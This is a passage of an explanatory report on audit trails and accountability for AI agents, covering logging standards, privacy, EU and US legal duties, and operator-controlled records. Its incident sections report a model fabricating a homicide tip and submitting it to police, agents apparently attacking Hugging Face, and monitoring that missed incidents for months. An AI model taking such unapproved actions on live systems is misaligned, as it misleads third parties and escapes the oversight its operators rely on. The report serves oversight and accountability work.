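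tianpan.co recommends creating one transaction identifier, say tx-440, when the user makes the request, and having every component write it into its own log. A separate program can then assemble a single record of what the user asked for, what the agent decided to do and what the tool executed. An outside mail service may not store tx-440. But it returns M-2291, so the runtime can record both identifiers in the same entry and complete the link from its own side.

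OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, provides common names for such identifiers. It calls the record of one operation a span and links spans from the same request with a shared trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds fields for AI systems, including one for the conversation and one for each model response. It also defines an operation type for executing a tool, and in the recorded messages each tool call has the same identifier as its result.

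The conversation identifier helps gather everything about a session, and Honeycomb, a monitoring company, advises passing it to tools that can accept it. It can't distinguish two emails from the same conversation, so the trail also needs the tool call's identifier. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, monitoring software should record the conversation identifier when it is readily available, but developers who manage the conversation history themselves may have to add it.

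These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes for AI systems in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including the first conventions for the Model Context Protocol and a rule that the name of a tool-execution span must include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A company that builds an audit trail on them should record which version it used, because a field may have a different name by the time an auditor looks for it.

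Monitoring data also can't replace the audit trail. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of events, which is enough to measure speed. WorkOS, which sells software for business applications, points out that an audit needs every action. A 1% sample would almost certainly omit the supplier email. These systems also usually store data that the operator can edit. The shared identifiers are still worth adopting because they can link the monitoring data to a complete, hash-chained trail.

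### Detail, privacy and storage

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave text out. At 512 bytes per entry and three entries per email, an agent that sends 200 emails a day would produce about 112 megabytes a year, plus the text of the emails. Storage is a bigger concern for very large systems. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, with a thousand records each, would produce about half a terabyte daily. Screenshots also take up a lot of space. An agent that works by looking at a screen can generate hundreds of megabytes or more in a single thousand-record run, and nobody can go back and capture an old screen.

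Privacy is the harder problem, because a log that contains every email is a target for thieves and can be used to monitor employees. OpenTelemetry leaves out message content unless a developer opts in, and warns that this content is likely to include personal data. With that default, the monitoring data could show that the agent ran send_email but not whether it wrote 14 May or 15 May.

As a compromise, an Acta receipt can store a hash in place of the text, but a plain hash offers little protection for short, predictable text. Someone who saw the hash of the supplier email could hash the same sentence with every date in May and find the one that matches. A keyed hash, which Shah and Kathrotia recommend for fixed identifiers, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. They would keep any text that reviewers need in a separate store with restricted access.

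Keeping the text separate from the chain also helps with deletion. Suppose an employee of the supplier asks the company to erase her personal data. If the chain includes only a hash of the text, the company can delete the text and still verify the chain, though nobody can read the entry any more. Removing the text would break the chain if the chain included it in full.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each entry's content with its own key, so a company can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. Deleting an entry's key doesn't erase the content, because the company can derive the key again from the batch's key. The researchers leave open whether destroying keys would satisfy data protection law, because the answer depends on the country and on what the remaining fields reveal.

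Access to the log should also be recorded. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export so that a reader can later see who inspected which entries. How long a company must keep the entries is partly a legal question, which the next section covers.

For the supplier email, it seems reasonable to keep an encrypted copy of the full address and text of every message that leaves the company, because a dispute is likely to depend on the exact wording. For documents the agent only read, a keyed hash and the location of each are often enough, provided the company keeps the documents.

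## Using the record to hold people and companies to account

Suppose the supplier sends a lorry on the old date, complains on 20 May that nobody told it about the change, and wants the customer to pay for the wasted journey. The customer has a complete and unaltered entry for call-71. To hold anyone accountable, the supplier still has to establish what happened, who authorised it, who knew and when, and who must answer for it. The entry is better evidence on some of these points than on others.

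| Question | What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The address, the text, the time and the mail service's response | Whether anyone at the supplier read the email |
| Under whose authority? | User u-88 approved this address and text at 10:41 | Whether her employer had allowed her to approve it |
| Who knew, and when? | When notices went out, and who opened the entry, if the store logs access | Whether those people understood what they saw |
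| Who must answer? | Which people and companies took part in each step | Whether any of them breached a duty |

Fault is the hardest of these to establish from a log. Suppose the email went to an address the supplier had stopped using. The user approved the address without checking it, her company had not updated its supplier list, and the model overlooked a newer address in the inbox. A good audit trail could document all of this but not show which failing makes someone liable, because that depends on how much care each party owed under contracts and laws, as determined by the courts.

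Intent causes a different problem because a model's own explanation is weak evidence, like the confessions of Grok and CofounderGPT. An investigator can question the user about what she meant and compare her answer with her other conduct. For the model, the investigator has to infer a purpose from what it received, what it did and any reasoning it wrote down, and two careful readers may infer different purposes.

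### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real, unsolved homicide. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company had not meant the model to submit a sensitive form on a real website. The test required the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page described the homicide and had a form for tips.

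The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police statement. Anthropic told the police it had discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. It then stopped the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October and met them on 8 October. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes a note at the end of Anthropic's report that gives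 8 October as the day the company shared its finding. The note may refer to the meeting. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Nobody had approved the tip, but Anthropic's instructions didn't clearly prohibit it either. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, which might cover a false tip to the police, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in PhillyVoice that agents should be told what they may do as well as what they may not. That would also make the record more useful, because an examiner could check each action against a list of permitted ones, and any action not on the list would be a breach.

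Anthropic concludes from its records that the model was apparently producing sample content for the task and not trying to mislead anyone, but adds that further analysis may change its view. The conclusion is plausible, because the task was to make up examples. But it wouldn't have helped a detective who read the tip, because the tip was false whatever the sender's intent.

Lior worries most about the scale on which agents could make such mistakes, but also about who answers for them. She writes that it can seem unfair to hold a company responsible for something it couldn't control, but that often no other person or organisation clearly controls the agent, and people it harms could have nobody to hold legally responsible. A log can't fill this gap in liability law, but it can draw attention to decisions that people did control. In this case, Anthropic chose to run the test on live websites,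 let it select pages at random and wrote the list of prohibitions.

### A record that nobody reads

For more than two months, Anthropic had a record of the tip in the transcript of the test, and the police had the tip itself but were unaware of it. Anderson reports in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (Associated Press) that officers found the submission in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

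The transcript was good enough to establish in September what the model had done in July, but it alerted nobody at the time. To do that, the runtime would have needed a well-chosen rule for when to notify staff. A notice for every submitted form would soon overwhelm the staff running a test in which submitting forms is routine. A rule limited to government sites would be more practical, but if it recognised them by the ending ".gov", it would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Holding each submission until a program or a person had cleared it would have been safer, since even an immediate notice arrives after the form has been sent. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has gone further and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

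The order in which Anthropic searched its records helps explain the delay. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reproduces the relevant passage of the company's report. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, where the model is supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to tests that deliberately allow it. Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as those it had already reported that summer, then for milder ones. That order is reasonable, but it means people affected by a mild incident wait the longest.

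The number of records is also a problem. In an account of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total.
2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

No team of people could read that many transcripts, so using a model is understandable. But the result depends on what the first scan looked for, how well one model judges the behaviour of others from the same company, and which transcripts the company includes. Anthropic's original review missed a set in which the model had internet access. The company noticed these transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found an incident from January in them.

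A log of the agent's actions also doesn't show what people in the company did after they learned of an incident. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asks for the internal rules on when staff must escalate incidents to leadership and report them to affected parties and the government. To answer questions about a particular case, a company also needs a record of how it handled that case, including when somebody first noticed, whom that person told, and who decided to notify or to wait. Only this kind of record can show what happened in the nine days between 28 September and 7 October. Anthropic says it shared the finding once its technical review was complete.

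### Reconstructing a failure from the logs

Much larger records can leave the same question open. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published reports on a July incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, along with a store of over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. This was enough to count the agents that took part, but METR could say only what their main motive seemed to be.

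Finding the cause of an ordinary failure is less ambitious than establishing a motive, but it is still difficult. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

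Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having language models find the same agent and step. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halved the section of the log it was searching. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than guessing.

Finding the decisive error is hard partly because of how it is defined. The reader has to imagine how the task would have continued if one step had been different, but the log contains only what happened. In the supplier example, the decisive error might be the step at which an agent read the old address from a list. The later send_email call used the address it was given, although it looks more like the source of the error.

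*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improves the results by making this reasoning explicit. The model infers the hidden cause of a suspicious step, proposes the smallest correction, then predicts whether the task would have succeeded with it. The method found the right step in 47.5% of cases on logs from automatically generated agent systems, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. It found 29.3% on the more complex logs from hand-built systems, compared with 12.1%.

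These figures come from models of 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may do better. But even at the best of these figures, a model would name the wrong step more than half the time, which is acceptable for a developer looking for a bug but far too unreliable for assigning blame. Shah and Kathrotia's results suggest that improving the records may help more than improving the models that read them. However, they planted the faults in their test, whereas the failures in Who&When were unplanned.

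### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
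| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them |

An agent that only emails suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator could keep no logs without breaching these articles. The log-keeping duties don't apply yet, either. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

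Article 12 is also less specific than the entries in the previous section. It requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system in use, but it sets out minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. It doesn't mention approvals for individual actions or require the log to be tamper-evident. The phrase "under its control" leaves another gap, since neither the provider's nor the deployer's duties cover a log that only the mail service holds.

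A six-month minimum may be too short. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and by then a company that deleted its transcripts as soon as the minimum period ended could have lost the evidence.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a spam folder doesn't seem to qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

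The European and Californian deadlines both depend on when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic notified the police nine or ten days after discovering the incident, which would have met a 15-day limit because the 72 days before the discovery wouldn't have counted. A reporting deadline therefore gives a company no reason to search its logs quickly, and might even discourage it from looking. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and deployers to monitor how they operate, since a company could otherwise keep every log the law requires without knowing what its agents have done.

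On the day Anthropic's report appeared, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The White House statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety. An announcement has less certain legal force than a statute, and "affected" is open to interpretation. For example, the police might say that a false tip affects them as soon as it enters their records, while a company might disagree if a filter caught the tip.

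### Machine records in American courts

If the supplier sued the customer in a US federal court, the customer would want to present its entry for call-71. It would first have to authenticate the entry by producing enough evidence for the court to find that the entry is what the customer claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that the system produces accurate results.

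Two rules from 2017 make this easier. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that the record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results, so nobody has to testify unless the other side raises a serious challenge. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, and the person usually certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash. Certification doesn't prove that the contents are true, so the supplier could still argue at trial that a certified entry is wrong.

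The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements that people make outside court. It generally doesn't apply to the time and the tool's name in the entry, because they come from the runtime. The user's approval and any reply from the supplier are statements by people, so the customer may need an exception to use them, such as the one in Rule 803(6) for records that a business makes routinely.

The model's sentence "I sent the email" fits this scheme badly. No person made the statement, so the hearsay rule offers little protection against it, and nobody can cross-examine the model. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment that would cover part of this problem. It would require courts to apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a person would need an expert. Simple scientific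 instruments are exempt. Under the normal timetable, the draft could not become binding before December 2027.

A party offering a model's analysis of which agent caused a failure would have to show that the method is reliable, and a method that finds the right step in 14% or even 47% of cases would have difficulty meeting that standard. This requirement would hardly affect a plain log entry, because recording that send_email ran at 10:42 requires no expertise.

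### NIST's work on agent identity

The entry for the supplier email names the user and the mailbox, but if five agents share that mailbox, it doesn't show which one acted. NIST is working on this problem. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, so that each has its own identity instead of using a person's login.

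In its concept paper, NIST asked for comments on, among other things, how organisations could make records of agents' actions tamper-proof and link each action to the person who authorised it. With that link, the entry for call-71 would show the agent, the user on whose behalf it acted and the limits of its permission. NIST also started a broader initiative on standards for AI agents in the same month. The concept paper imposes no duties and only describes a project that NIST might carry out, so companies can't yet comply with it. It could still matter in a later dispute, because courts and customers often look to NIST's publications when judging whether a company's security practices were reasonable.

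### When the operator controls the log

The supplier has reason to distrust the customer's record, because the customer wrote it, stores it and benefits if it shows the email was sent. The public is in a similar position with the Philadelphia tip. Almost everything known about the test comes from Anthropic, which decided what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without that information outsiders can't check the account.

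An operator's log can have unintended gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how an internal setting disabled both safety filters and logging on platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic published a risk report in February while the gap was still open, and later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar issues existed.

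Outside auditors are the usual remedy. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification. Illinois lawmakers considered independent audits in a bill, SB 315. In September 2026, several leading AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump that includes outside auditors, but it isn't legally enforceable. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

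Audits can help even before the auditor reads anything, as when Anthropic found its January incident while preparing transcripts for METR. But Anthropic was selecting those transcripts, and an auditor who receives a selection can't find what the operator overlooked or left out. The auditor should be able to draw samples from the original store and compare them with a separate source, such as the company's network logs, which would show connections to outside websites that no transcript mentions.

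Publishing the log's latest hash would have protected the July transcript from undetected changes, but it wouldn't have led anyone to read the transcript sooner.

The operator has a harder time influencing the recipient's own records. Anthropic couldn't have deleted the tip from the police website, and the police could confirm for themselves that it was marked as spam. In the other July incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out. A victim that monitors its systems can know about an attack before the operator does.

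But the recipient may not know who was responsible. The police received an unsigned message that read as if a witness had written it, and they learned only from Anthropic that a model had sent it. Domain authentication would have identified the sending company if the tip had come by email, but an anonymous web form has no equivalent. Requiring agents to identify themselves on such forms would help with honest operators, but extending the requirement to people could deter real witnesses who are afraid to give their names.

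The supplier is better placed than the police were, because it knows who its customer is. It can ask whoever runs its mail server for the log of 10 May. If the log lists the email, the message reached the server, and the supplier has to find out why nobody acted on it. If the email isn't listed, the customer's entry for call-71 may still be accurate, since "Accepted for sending" is only the mail service's response. The next record to check is then the mail service's, which neither the supplier nor the customer controls.
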